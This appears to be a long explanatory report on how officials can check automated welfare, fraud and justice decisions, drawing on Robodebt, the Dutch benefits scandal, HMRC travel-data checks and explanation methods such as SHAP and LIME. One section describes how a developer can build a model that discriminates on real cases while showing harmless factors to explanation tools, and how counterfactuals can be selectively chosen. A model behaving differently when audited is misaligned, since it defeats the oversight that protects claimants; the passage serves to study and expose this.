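| Similar past cases | One case and its closest matches | How did cases like this turn out? | Unequal treatment of cases that look alike | Mistakes that all the cases share, and legal differences outside the model's features |
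| Process transparency | The path from legal rule and source data to the decision | Are the facts true, and does the law allow each step? | Another person's payslip, an outdated rule, or a score treated as proof | A convincing forgery, the internal logic of a black box, and patterns that appear only across many cases |

Even when the process is transparent, an explanation of one output can give reviewers information they would otherwise lack. In the Dutch benefits case, an accurate breakdown of how each input affected a family's score could have shown reviewers that nationality had raised it, which a complete case file would not have shown.

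Policy documents do not always separate process transparency from explanations of single outputs. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Commission's expert group on AI divided transparency into traceability, communication and explainability. Traceability means keeping records of the data and processes behind an output, and communication means telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Explainability covers individual decisions, the organisational process, the design choices and the reasons for using the system, so it comes close to process transparency. An authority that promises its officials "explainable AI" may mean explainability in this broad sense or only a list of ten factors behind an output.

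In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of the technical skill needed to understand code, and the complexity of machine learning, which even experts can fail to understand. DWP's redactions are an example of secrecy. The scatter plot that Rajiv's data scientists wrongly thought everyone could read shows the effect of a gap in skills, and the Swedish employment service's neural network is an example of complexity. Explanation methods mostly address complexity. The invented fraud model has only three coefficients, and the authority could publish and explain them all. An official who knew them would still have to look at the payslip.

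### What explanations could have done in Rotterdam

A real welfare system in Rotterdam had many more places where errors could arise. The city used a model to help choose which recipients of social assistance to re-examine, and in 2019 the model prompted 22 per cent of the city's fraud investigations. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which adds together the results of many small decision trees, and it used 315 features. The city stopped using it in 2021, and the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports later published the model's code and training data.

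Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, used this material and official reports to map how the city's staff and the model worked together. They identified five hazards:

- The data could be poor or biased.
- Staff could be unable to interpret the results or object to them.
- The city did not tell recipients that a model had selected them, and the staff who investigated them may not have known either.
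- Recipients could be slow to complain because they depended on the benefit.
- The model could keep selecting people whom investigators had already cleared.

The researchers then assumed the best possible explanations, both faithful and meaningful, and asked which of these hazards such explanations would reduce. They concluded that explanations could reasonably mitigate only two, apparently the problems with interpretation and with complaints. The other hazards required different changes. For example, staff could have avoided pointless repeat investigations by checking how often the city had already investigated someone. To improve the data, the city needed people who could judge whether a feature was subjective or a proxy for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity.

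Even the two hazards within reach posed practical problems. Some of the counterfactuals the researchers generated for the model changed as many as 70 features, too many to be of use to a recipient or an official. The 315 features also form 49,455 pairs, so nobody could inspect every way two of them might combine.

"Two out of five" is not a measured success rate. The hazards are hypothetical, the city declined to be interviewed, and the researchers accept that other analysts might have listed different ones. But their argument doesn't depend on the exact count, because even a perfect explanation of the model would not remove a hazard that comes from a caseworker's notes or from a missing check of earlier investigations.

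### Explanations that conflict

The explanations in the fraud example were exact because the model was simple. For complex models, developers usually rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model gives its result. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that these only approximate a system's outputs and do not describe how it reasons. This fairly describes LIME, whose simpler model only imitated the Swedish employment service's neural network. It does not hold for every post-hoc explanation, since SHAP's contributions for the fraud model follow directly from its coefficients.

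Different methods can also explain the same result differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had encountered such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86 per cent of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do. An official who sees only one list of factors is in a weaker position than these specialists, because the screen does not show that another method would have given a different list.

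*GRANITE* (2026) traces the disagreement to two choices: how a method handles missing facts, and how it divides the credit when facts act together. Suppose people who have just moved often return forms late because their post goes to the old address. To measure the effect of the late form, SHAP has to calculate what the model would predict without that fact. It could use the average for all claimants or the average for people who have moved, and the contributions would differ.

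Sarpong and Commey therefore think many apparent conflicts occur because the methods calculate different things. Before calling a conflict a real disagreement, they recommend checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and comparison, and have run long enough to give stable results. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a useful source of insight into a model. That makes sense for a developer who has time to investigate, but an official with one claimant's file does not have that time. The authority would have to choose a method in advance, record its settings and explain what its numbers mean.

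An explanation depends on the type of model as well as the explanation method. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models that made the same yes-or-no predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4 per cent of the comparisons, SHAP ranked the factors very differently for the two models. In one example, both models rate a defendant as high risk, but the main factor is previous convictions for a model built from decision trees and age for a logistic regression. Each explanation can be faithful to its own model. A linear model, such as a logistic regression, gives each factor a fixed effect, whereas a decision tree can make the effect of one factor depend on another.

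The study is a preprint by a single author. Two models that agree on yes or no can still give different probabilities, so some of the disagreement between their explanations may reflect real differences between their scores. Still, the study shows that "age was the main factor" describes how one model, among several that would have reached the same result, used the defendant's data. An official should not read it as a finding about the defendant.

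### Explanations that mislead

A developer can also manipulate an explanation. LIME and a common version of SHAP work by feeding the model many altered copies of a case and observing how the output changes. Many of these copies combine facts that would not occur together in a real person. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer builds a model that discriminates on realistic cases but uses harmless factors whenever the data look artificial. The explanation then mostly reflects the harmless factors, while real claimants face discrimination.

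Counterfactuals allow a simpler kind of manipulation, which is choosing a convenient one. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender who tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. He doesn't mention that she would also have got it if she had been a man, although he claims to prefer explanations that change fewer facts. The researchers found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure could struggle to detect such selection, because valid counterfactuals often varied more among themselves than deliberate selection changed them.

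These demonstrations show that manipulation is possible, but not that public authorities practise it. An official could be misled even if nobody intended it, because many counterfactual methods search only some of the possibilities, and a small change in their settings can produce a different explanation. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch bad explanations afterwards. If an authority follows that advice, its officials can at least find out how the software chose the explanation they see.

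Sarpong and Commey review several ways to test whether an attribution is faithful. Researchers can remove the facts that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the model's prediction changes much. However, this can create a case unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change only because the case is unusual. Another test is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot have been describing what the model learned. Researchers can also plant a misleading clue in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it and check whether the explanation identifies it.

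These tests often disagree about which method is best, and passing one doesn't guarantee that an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Officials have even less to go on, because they naturally judge an explanation by whether it sounds right. A fraud investigator who has always distrusted people who move often may readily accept an explanation that lists address changes as the main factor, even if the model gave them little weight.

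### Models that need no separate explanation

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Buszydlik and colleagues repeat her point that a simplified explanation can never be completely faithful to a complex model, because if it were, an authority could use the simple version to make the recommendation. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar case for models such as linear regressions and decision trees, whose structure provides an exact explanation.

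The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues note that deep neural networks often outperform them. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports Rudin's reply that interpretable models can do about as well when the data are well prepared and the features are meaningful. It also cites a 2023 comparison in which interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as black boxes did. The Swedish employment service's own tests also support this reply, although its simpler models predicted a slightly different outcome. Welfare and justice agencies mostly hold a limited number of meaningful facts about each person, so Rudin's argument is stronger for their data than for images or free text.

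A second reply is that post-hoc explanations are useful despite being imperfect. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues that they can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions, even though the system remains a black box. An official might similarly benefit from learning that a model tends to give high scores to people who have recently moved. But the argument is about medicine, and it supports using explanations to learn how a model generally behaves more than to establish what happened in one case.

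Rudin's proposal also has limits unrelated to accuracy. Buszydlik and colleagues think that even a simple logistic regression would have been inscrutable with 315 features, and that several of Rotterdam's major hazards would have remained. The invented fraud model is fully interpretable, and it still flagged a claimant because of someone else's payslip. An authority that has a simple model of comparable accuracy should prefer it, because its officials then have one less thing to doubt, but they still have to check the file.

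### When an explanation leads to the right record

In the fraud example, the explanation did help the official find the error. The mismatch accounted for 1.08 of the 1.78 points that separated this claimant from the average, so an official who had ten minutes was right to begin with the income records. Without the list of factors, the official would have had to search the whole file, as the Dutch benefits reviewers did.

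This worked because the false fact had raised the score, the explanation was faithful, and its label pointed the official to a document they could open. "Income mismatch" suggests comparing a payslip with a declaration. The Swedish tool's "city of residence" label gave an official much less to check, because the city could be correct while the model's inference from it was doubtful.

Sometimes an official needs to check a lower-ranked factor. Suppose the payslip was genuine but the office had wrongly recorded a form as late. The late form contributed only 0.30, the least of the three factors, so an official who checked only the top factor would miss the error. Yet correcting it would lower the probability to 0.27 and remove the flag. A list of every fact that could reverse the result on its own would be a better guide here than a ranking, and for a model with three features it would fit on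 one line.

Neither list would include a fact that the model never received. If the claimant had phoned to report a new job, and a caseworker had recorded this in a note that the model did not use, the official would have to read the note to learn that the mismatch had an innocent explanation.

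## Which parts of the process must be open to checking?

A caseworker's note of a phone call is one of many records outside the model that an official may need. The path to a decision starts with the law and ends with a recorded outcome, and a mistake anywhere along it can reach the claimant. Officials can check some stages themselves within a single case. Other stages need a lawyer, a programmer or a statistician:

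| Stage | What can go wrong | Record that would reveal it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rule and its translation into software | The code applies a different test from the law | The coded rule next to the legal provision, with any legal advice | A lawyer and a programmer, though an official may notice an odd result |
| Source data and their linking | A figure is false, out of date or about someone else | The origin of each figure and the details that linked it to this person | The official, if the figure leads back to its source |
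| Model or rule set | A formula or weight is wrong | Test cases with known answers, and a history of versions | A specialist |
| Threshold and selection of cases | A cut-off moves, or the software includes people it should exempt | Dated thresholds and exemptions, and the reason for selecting this case | The official for one case, a specialist for patterns across cases |
| Presentation on screen | A label claims more than the data support, or leaves out a relevant fact | A copy of the screen, with a definition of each label | The official, with access to the full file |
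| The official's own findings | The official adopts the recommendation without evidence | Notes that connect each finding to a document | The official, and later a colleague |
| Record of the decision | The stated reasons do not support the outcome, or a correction never reaches other systems | The final reasons, later changes and a list of who received the result | The official, and later a reviewer |

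Nobody could expect an official to repeat a specialist's work on every file. Where a stage depends on that work, the official might instead check a dated note of who tested the formula or approved the coded rule, and what they compared it with.

### A simple rule that broke the law

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services, which ran it, began in 2015 and looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients had reported their earnings by the fortnight, but the tax office data gave income for a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, describes how the department compared the two:

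1. The software took the person's employment income for the year from tax office data.
2. It spread this income evenly over all the fortnights in the year.
3. It calculated how far the average exceeded the income the person had reported for a given fortnight.
4. The department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment of the benefit it attributed to the missing income.

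Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit. The tax office correctly records $26,000. Averaging assigns her 26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 for which she truthfully reported no earnings, so she appears to have hidden $13,000. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100 a fortnight (an invented rate), the department would demand 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $5,850 from her, although she owes nothing.

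The errors do not cancel out over a year, because only fortnights in which the average exceeds the reported income count. For someone who reports truthfully, the income that appears to be missing is:

$$\text{apparent under-reporting} = \sum_{t \in B} \max(0,\ \bar{y} - y_t)$$

Here B is the set of fortnights on benefit, $y_t$ is what the person earned in fortnight t, and $\bar{y}$ is the average for the year. A fortnight of high earnings adds zero to the sum rather than reducing it, so anyone who was on benefit all year and whose earnings varied would seem to have hidden earnings. An expert report to the later public inquiry, summarised by its author on Austaxpolicy, points out that earnings were unlikely to be stable for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

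That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme's use of averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act 1991. Yet the woman's tax data are correct, and a short, completely faithful explanation of the output could state that her average fortnightly income was $1,000 and that she had reported none. The fault is in assuming that someone who earned $26,000 in a year must have earned $1,000 in a particular fortnight.

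*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) argues that the algorithm's simplicity made its harms entirely predictable. It quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the scheme's online phase. An official who saw identical earnings in all 26 fortnights could have asked for payslips. Instead, the scheme left benefit recipients to find their payslips, which could be years old. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* quotes a lawyer who says this shifted the burden of proof from the government to recipients.

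An official who corrected one file would have left the rule in place for everyone else. Lawyers had to judge whether the law allowed averaging, and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had legal advice from 2014 that it might not. According to the royal commission, the proposal that Cabinet ministers considered in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal obstacles to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one public servant had intentionally misled Social Services officers while that proposal was being prepared. It found that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and decided that it complied with the law.

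The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke social security law. According to Murray and colleagues, the scheme was meant to save money but cost A$565 million.

The Ombudsman had investigators and still reached the wrong conclusion, so access to the code would hardly have been enough for an official. The useful record would have been the legal advice, kept with the rule it concerned. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that independent experts be able to examine the business rules and algorithms of automated systems, while frontline staff get better ways to report problems to managers who must respond. Frontline staff are the most likely to notice that a rule gives strange results, even if they cannot say which section of the law it breaks.

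### Source data and the check that HMRC removed

The woman's tax record in the Robodebt example was accurate, but HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, recently stopped thousands of families' Child Benefit because of inaccurate records. In 2021, HMRC saw an opportunity to match Child Benefit claims against Home Office airline data to find claimants who had been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

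During a pilot from March to December 2024, HMRC first checked its Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which records employees' wages. If a claimant still had a job in Britain during or after the supposed absence, HMRC opened no enquiry and kept paying. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), this check removed 12 per cent of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 claimants in the pilot while it made further enquiries.

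HMRC dropped the PAYE check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. The government said in an answer published by the UK Parliament (2025) that HMRC had left the check out of around 23,500 enquiries to streamline the process. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* says that, as a result, eligible claimants temporarily lost their payments much more often. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that about 23,800 families had their payments stopped. HMRC had wrongly suspended payments to around 13,700 of them, about 59 per cent of the cases it had resolved, and found about 9,600 ineligible.

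Some of the travel records were airline bookings that nobody had used. One family did not fly because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other people had booked business trips, then changed their plans without cancelling the outward flight. An official who knew that "left the UK" could mean "had a booking to leave the UK" would have had an obvious reason to look for other evidence.

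The PAYE check would not have been enough by itself. If it had again removed 12 per cent of matches, it would have spared fewer than 3,000 families, although the pilot and the expansion may have covered different kinds of claimant. A parent without a job has no recent wages for HMRC to find, so the check could not have cleared them. The official would also need to know how the Home Office records a departure, and whether a missing return journey means the person stayed abroad or the data are incomplete.

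An official is best placed to find a mistake at this stage. The official needs no statistical training to look up one person's wages, and a school or doctor's record could show that the family had been at home. A specialist would still have to measure how often bookings and departures differ, because one official sees too few cases to know.

### A formula nobody had tested

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, partly using OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), reports that someone had swapped formulas in one of the service's algorithms, so the tool had never predicted reoffending accurately. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations misjudged the risk. Security Management's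 *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* describes OxRec as especially risky and reports that the faulty algorithm also contained variables that could lead to discrimination.

The probation service had used OxRec since 2018, the state secretary for justice told parliament (van Bruggen, 2026). Officers therefore worked with it for more than seven years before the inspectorate published its findings. An officer could have confirmed every fact about a suspect and still received the wrong risk level. A list of the factors behind the result might also have looked sensible, because a misplaced formula can still use relevant facts.

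A specialist could have found the mistake by inventing a few test cases, calculating their scores by hand from the original formulas and comparing them with the software's. The probation service could have done this before any officer used OxRec, and again after every update. Officers would then need to know only that the current version had passed.

The Dutch justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) says that OxRec will stay out of use until the service has made all the improvements. It also says that organisations under its responsibility publish their algorithms in a national register. A register entry would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas only if it had included the formulas or the test results, as well as the tool's purpose and inputs.

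### How selection can become a reason

A correct score can still lead to the wrong treatment if the threshold is wrong or out of date. Officials at the Swedish employment service could have used a dated list of thresholds to see whether one had changed.

Authorities also decide which people their software should exclude. Australia's royal commission recommended that the welfare agency document which groups a compliance programme is meant to exclude and, where technically possible, include the method for excluding them in the technical specification. Without this documentation, an official might assume that the software had already excluded vulnerable people when it had not. The official can ask whether an exemption covers the person in the file, but only someone who can test the code can establish whether the software applies that exemption.

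The fact that a case was selected can then start to look like evidence. *AI Trust in business processes* (2020) gives an example from lending, where a model uses the applicant's details and the steps the application has gone through to predict whether a bank will approve a loan. LIME, the explanation method that the Swedish employment service used, suggests that one application failed because the bank sent it to a skilled agent.

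Someone who knows the bank's process would recognise that large loan requests from people with low credit scores usually go to skilled agents. The size of the loan and the credit score explain both the referral and the refusal. LIME may have correctly identified what the model relied on, but its explanation makes the referral look like a cause of the refusal. A benefits official could likewise mistake a referral for a cause when a file is marked "referred to fraud team", unless the file also records the reason for the referral.

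### From the screen to the decision record

The screen may be the only part of the process that an official regularly sees, so an imprecise label there can mislead the official even when the earlier stages were done carefully. "No return flight found" and "living abroad" could come from the same travel record but can lead to different decisions. The authority should keep the wording the official saw as well as the underlying data. Otherwise a later reviewer could not tell whether the official ignored a warning or never received one.

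The official's own findings should have sources too. A hearing decision from California shows what this can look like. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, reproduce it from the state's public register of appeals. San Diego County had ended a man's CalFresh benefits, which help people with low incomes buy food. The hearing decision sets out the calculation:

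- He expected to work 14 hours a week at $12 an hour, or $336 every two weeks. The county multiplied this by 2.167 to get $728.11 a month.
- A verification report from 11 June 2020 showed unemployment benefit of $900 every two weeks, or $1,950.30 a month.
- The total was $2,678.41. The ordinary limit for one person was $1,354, and a more generous limit that applied to some households was $2,082.

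An official can check each line separately. The man did not dispute the amounts, but he said someone had told him that unemployment benefit would not count as income. The hearing decision cites the regulation that counts it. The county's notice, as the paper quotes it, said only that his gross income was above the limit for a household of one. Both documents gave the right reason, but only the hearing decision would have helped an official who suspected that the county had used the wrong hourly wage.

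A decision record also has to track what happens to the decision after the official signs it. The Dutch benefits office used its risk scores in settings they were not designed for. If an official later finds that a score or fact was wrong, the authority needs a list of the people and systems that received it, or those recipients will keep relying on it.

### Reviewability

The evidence of these failures was in different places, including a legal opinion and an airline booking. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes a framework, called reviewability, for keeping such records together. Under this framework, the people who run a decision process record its technical and organisational steps well enough for others to review both individual decisions and the process as a whole.

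Under English administrative law, courts mostly examine how a public body reached a decision, and only rarely whether the outcome was right. A decision-maker may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. They must consider all relevant information, ignore irrelevant information and not rely on incorrect facts. Cobbe and colleagues argue that reviewers can often check whether officials met these duties without understanding a model's inner workings. They can look at which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on, what information someone entered for the case and which outputs the official relied on.

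The framework has four stages:

- **Commissioning** covers why the authority wants the system, what it buys and from whom, and how it has assessed the risks. Managers should keep the legal basis, impact assessments, contracts and minutes of relevant meetings.
- **Model building** covers collecting and preparing data, then training and testing the model. Developers should record where the data came from, which stand-ins they used for things they could not measure, and which alternatives they rejected.
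- **Decision-making** covers how staff put the system into operation, use it and act on the results. The records include manuals and training, the inputs and outputs in each case, what the user saw, and what happened after the decision.
- **Investigation** covers audits and disclosure to others. The authority should record what auditors found and what it changed as a result.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that accounts of the model alone leave out much of the decision process, because problems often begin in a system's purpose or in mistaken assumptions about its use. Information about a technical component also cannot adequately describe what people did with it. They use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where staff don't think to record an organisational decision because they don't realise that anyone will need the record. When records are partial, a reviewer may wrongly blame the one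 stage that was well documented.

Robodebt supports the argument against model-only accounts particularly well, because it had no machine learning to explain and the crucial document came from the commissioning stage. OxRec supports it less well, because the swapped formulas were inside the tool and a conventional technical test would have been the right remedy. The framework includes such tests, and the argument is no reason to spend less effort on checking models.

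A reviewer can also use the framework's records to learn about choices that have no purely technical answer. Cobbe and colleagues describe a dispute over an American model that predicted reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model had rated black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at broadly the same rate. In practice, a model cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness at once, so the authority has to choose between them and record its choice. An official reviewing a single case cannot make that choice, but should know which definition the system uses.

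Cobbe and colleagues want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate to the need and comprehensible to their intended reader. They do not want authorities to record everything, because too much information can hide the important parts and detailed records about vulnerable people create privacy risks. They also insist that authorities record what staff actually do, because daily practice often departs from the manual. A rule requiring officials to read the whole file is weak evidence that they do so if they normally have time only for the summary.

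The framework is a proposal, presented without a trial. It leaves the choice of records to each setting and calls for more research on implementation. The records are intended for many possible readers, including regulators, courts and the system's own developers, most of whom read them after the decision. The official is unusual in having to use some of the same records to make the decision and then account for it to these later readers. A log that can be retrieved only after the decision does not help the official make it.

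### Following a figure back to its source

Provenance records can help with that problem if an official can open them from the figure in question. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general format that describes the history of a piece of information using three types of item. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a figure. An activity, such as a calculation, uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an activity. Named links between these items form a graph that a person or a program can follow backwards.

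For the woman in the Robodebt example, the trail from a debt notice might look like this:

1. The debt notice (entity) came from a comparison (activity), for which the Department of Human Services (agent) was responsible.
2. The comparison used two entities: her report of zero income and a figure of $1,000.
3. The figure of $1,000 came from an averaging calculation (activity).
4. That calculation used her annual income of $26,000 (entity), which the tax office (agent) supplied.

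The trail stops at the annual total, with no payslip or other record of what she earned in that fortnight. An official who followed it would find within a few steps that the $1,000 was inferred, even though it looked like a recorded fact.

*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) describes how to build explanations from such trails. Developers first decide which explanations people will need, then design templates, which are standard patterns of entities, activities and agents that the software fills in for each case. The software uses queries to find the relevant items in the completed graph and writes an explanation from them. The official might see a sentence such as "The department calculated this fortnight's income from an annual total", with a link to that total.

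The method depends on developers anticipating what officials will ask. The recorded trail must contain enough detail to support every explanation the developers specified, but it may not answer a question they did not expect. If the developers of the travel-data check had recorded only "Home Office departure record", the trail would be correct but would not show that the record began as a booking. PROV provides the structure for a figure's history, but people must decide how far back that history should go.

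Provenance also cannot show that a source is true or that the law allows its use. An official who traces the debt notice back to its sources can see the averaging, but would find nothing wrong with it if they believed averaging was lawful. Someone has to compare the calculation with the statute to detect that error.

### Statutes as executable rules

That comparison is easier if the statute itself is written in a form that a computer can run. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla describe a more recent movement, Rules as Code, whose supporters want governments to write executable rules while they draft the law, so that each agency does not have to interpret the finished text for its own software.

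An official could then see the rule, its legal citation and the facts that satisfied each condition. Lawyers and programmers could also test it on invented cases before anyone's benefits depended on it. Two possible rules for fortnightly income show how this works:

| Invented person | Earnings in the fortnight | Earnings in the year | Rule A: what the person earned in the fortnight | Rule B: annual earnings ÷ 26 |
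|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady worker | $1,000 | $26,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Worker who lost her job halfway through the year | $0 | $26,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Both rules give the same result for the steady worker, so a team that tested only people like him would approve either one. The rules give different results for the woman who lost her job. Testers need to think of awkward cases like hers, and officials who meet such people every week could suggest many.

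Executable rules can be precise and still be wrong. Robodebt was a system of coded rules. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", because it would go on applying its rules until a person changed them. Rule B is as easy to run and explain as Rule A, and its only defect is that it does not match the law. A computer cannot detect this mismatch unless someone has encoded the law correctly elsewhere.

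Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also note that experts have usually had to code legal rules by hand and revise them whenever the law changes, and that two experts may code the same provision differently. Each coded rule should therefore keep a citation to its legal source. Some provisions are also hard to code because they contain open standards or leave room for discretion. A program can compare an income with a limit much more reliably than it can decide whether two people live together as a couple, and questions of the second kind are common in sensitive cases.

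### Recording objections as well as reasons

Argumentation systems handle disputed conclusions better, because they store the objections to a conclusion along with the reasons for it. Experts write rules that turn facts into arguments and specify which arguments attack which others. The software accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that the accepted ones defeat, and repeats this with those that remain.

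The disputed Robodebt fortnight could produce these arguments:

- **A:** Her average income was $1,000 and she reported zero, so she under-reported.
- **B:** Her job had ended before this fortnight, so the average does not show what she earned in it.
- **C:** The end date in the file belongs to another employee, so it cannot support B.

If the file supports only A and B, the software accepts B because nothing attacks it, and rejects A. If C also applies, it defeats B, and the software accepts A instead. The official can see that the result now depends on whose end date is in the file, and can check the document that contains the date. A list of weighted factors would not have shown how the date affected the argument.

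The Dutch police have applied this approach to complaints about online trade fraud, such as a seller who takes payment and sends nothing. The software gathers facts from the complaint, prompts the complainant for any that are missing and determines whether the arguments support a finding of fraud. The questions stop when no further answer could change the conclusion. Officials in other fields could use the same rule to identify which gaps in a file could still change the decision.

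Trade fraud follows a fairly small number of patterns, which experts can write down as rules. Benefits law covers many more situations, and people describe their circumstances in ways that software may misread. The result also depends on which objections the experts thought of. If the designers of Robodebt had built an argumentation system and left out B, the software would have accepted A unopposed. Even with B, it would have reinstated A after the mistake about the end date. Averaging was never a lawful substitute for her actual earnings, but a lawyer would have had to add that objection and make it apply in every case.

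### Checking an explanation against the statute

Writing all these rules by hand is slow, so Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla gave part of the work to a language model. Their neuro-symbolic system, which combines a neural network with formal logic, tests whether an agency's stated reason for a decision can justify that decision under California's CalFresh regulations.

OpenAI's o1 model first translates each provision into a logical rule, which the system stores with its citation. The income rule looks like this:

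$$\text{gross income} > \text{limit for household size} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not eligible}$$

The same model translates the agency's explanation, using the same legal vocabulary. The researchers then add the facts of the case from the hearing decision. A program called a solver checks whether all the logical statements can be true together. If they conflict, it returns a small group of rules that cause the conflict, with their citations.

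In the San Diego case, the county had ended the man's benefits, and his income of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit that the researchers entered. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same explanation, the solver reported a conflict and cited the income provision, because an income above the limit cannot justify an approval.

They repeated this with 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case appeared once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The system was right in about 98 per cent of the 100 tests, and all its mistakes concerned student status.

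It did less well at identifying the relevant provisions. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship, where a score of 1 means that the system returned every correct provision and no others. The researchers say the expected provision consistently appeared in the results. If so, a score of 0.51 means that roughly two irrelevant provisions came with each correct one. An official could still use such a list, since reading three provisions takes much less time than searching the whole manual.

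The accuracy figure is weak evidence that the method catches the mistakes officials need help with. Reversing the outcome produces notices like "your income is too high, so you qualify", which any caseworker would question without a solver. The tests included no outdated income limits or forgotten exemptions. Each case also rested on a single provision, whereas real decisions often combine several. The paper claims that the method reveals violations in explanations that seem reasonable to human readers, but the researchers did not show them to any readers for comparison.

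The language model also translated both the law and the explanation. If it mistranslated a term the same way both times, the two translations would agree and the solver would find no conflict. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that translation errors can affect the result, that their rules do not capture discretion, and that nobody has yet tried the system in an agency's daily work. They present the system as a proof of concept that could help staff check a notice before sending it.

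The solver also does not verify the facts it is given. It can compare $2,678.41 with a limit but cannot check whether the man worked 14 hours a week. Had the Robodebt department entered $1,000 as the woman's fortnightly income, the solver would have confirmed that she under-reported. It could have found the error only if someone had encoded the law's method of calculating fortnightly income and the file had shown that the $1,000 was an average.

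## Must the official know how the system reached its answer, or only whether the answer is right?

The solver built by Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tests whether an agency's stated reason can support its decision. It would pass a sound reason even if the agency had decided for another reason. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much that matters. Some argue that an official needs to know only the justification, meaning the reasons that make a decision correct. Others think the official must also know what produced the recommendation.

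An invented case makes the positions easier to compare. An authority pays hardship grants but may refuse one if the applicant's savings are "enough to meet essential costs". Its guidance sets no period that the savings must cover. Marta, a foreign national, has €900 in savings and essential costs of €600 a month. The software recommends refusal and attaches a short text stating that her savings cover a month and a half of essential costs, so she can manage for now. Her bank statement confirms the €900, and the law allows an official to treat a month and a half as enough.

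However, the software has learned from past decisions to recommend refusal once savings cover one month for a foreign national or three months for a citizen. Jan, a citizen with the same savings and costs as Marta, therefore gets a recommendation to pay, but the official who handles Marta's file never sees Jan's.

### The argument for justification alone

Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. An official may refuse a claim out of dislike for the claimant (the motivating reason) and still reach the right result because the claimant's income is over the limit (the normative reason). Similarly, what caused a model's output can differ from what makes the output correct.

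Some philosophers conclude from this that justification removes any need for transparency, by which they mean openness about a model's inner workings. The argument has five steps:

1. The official's task is to decide correctly, and a decision is correct if the case has the features that the relevant standard requires.
2. Models rarely use those features directly. They use proxies, which are facts that tend to occur together with them.
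3. An account of how the output arose therefore gives the official a list of proxies. It does not show whether the features that matter are present.
4. A justification names those features, so the official can check them.
5. The other things people want from transparency, such as fair procedure and the chance to contest a decision, also depend on whether someone can defend the decision with good reasons.

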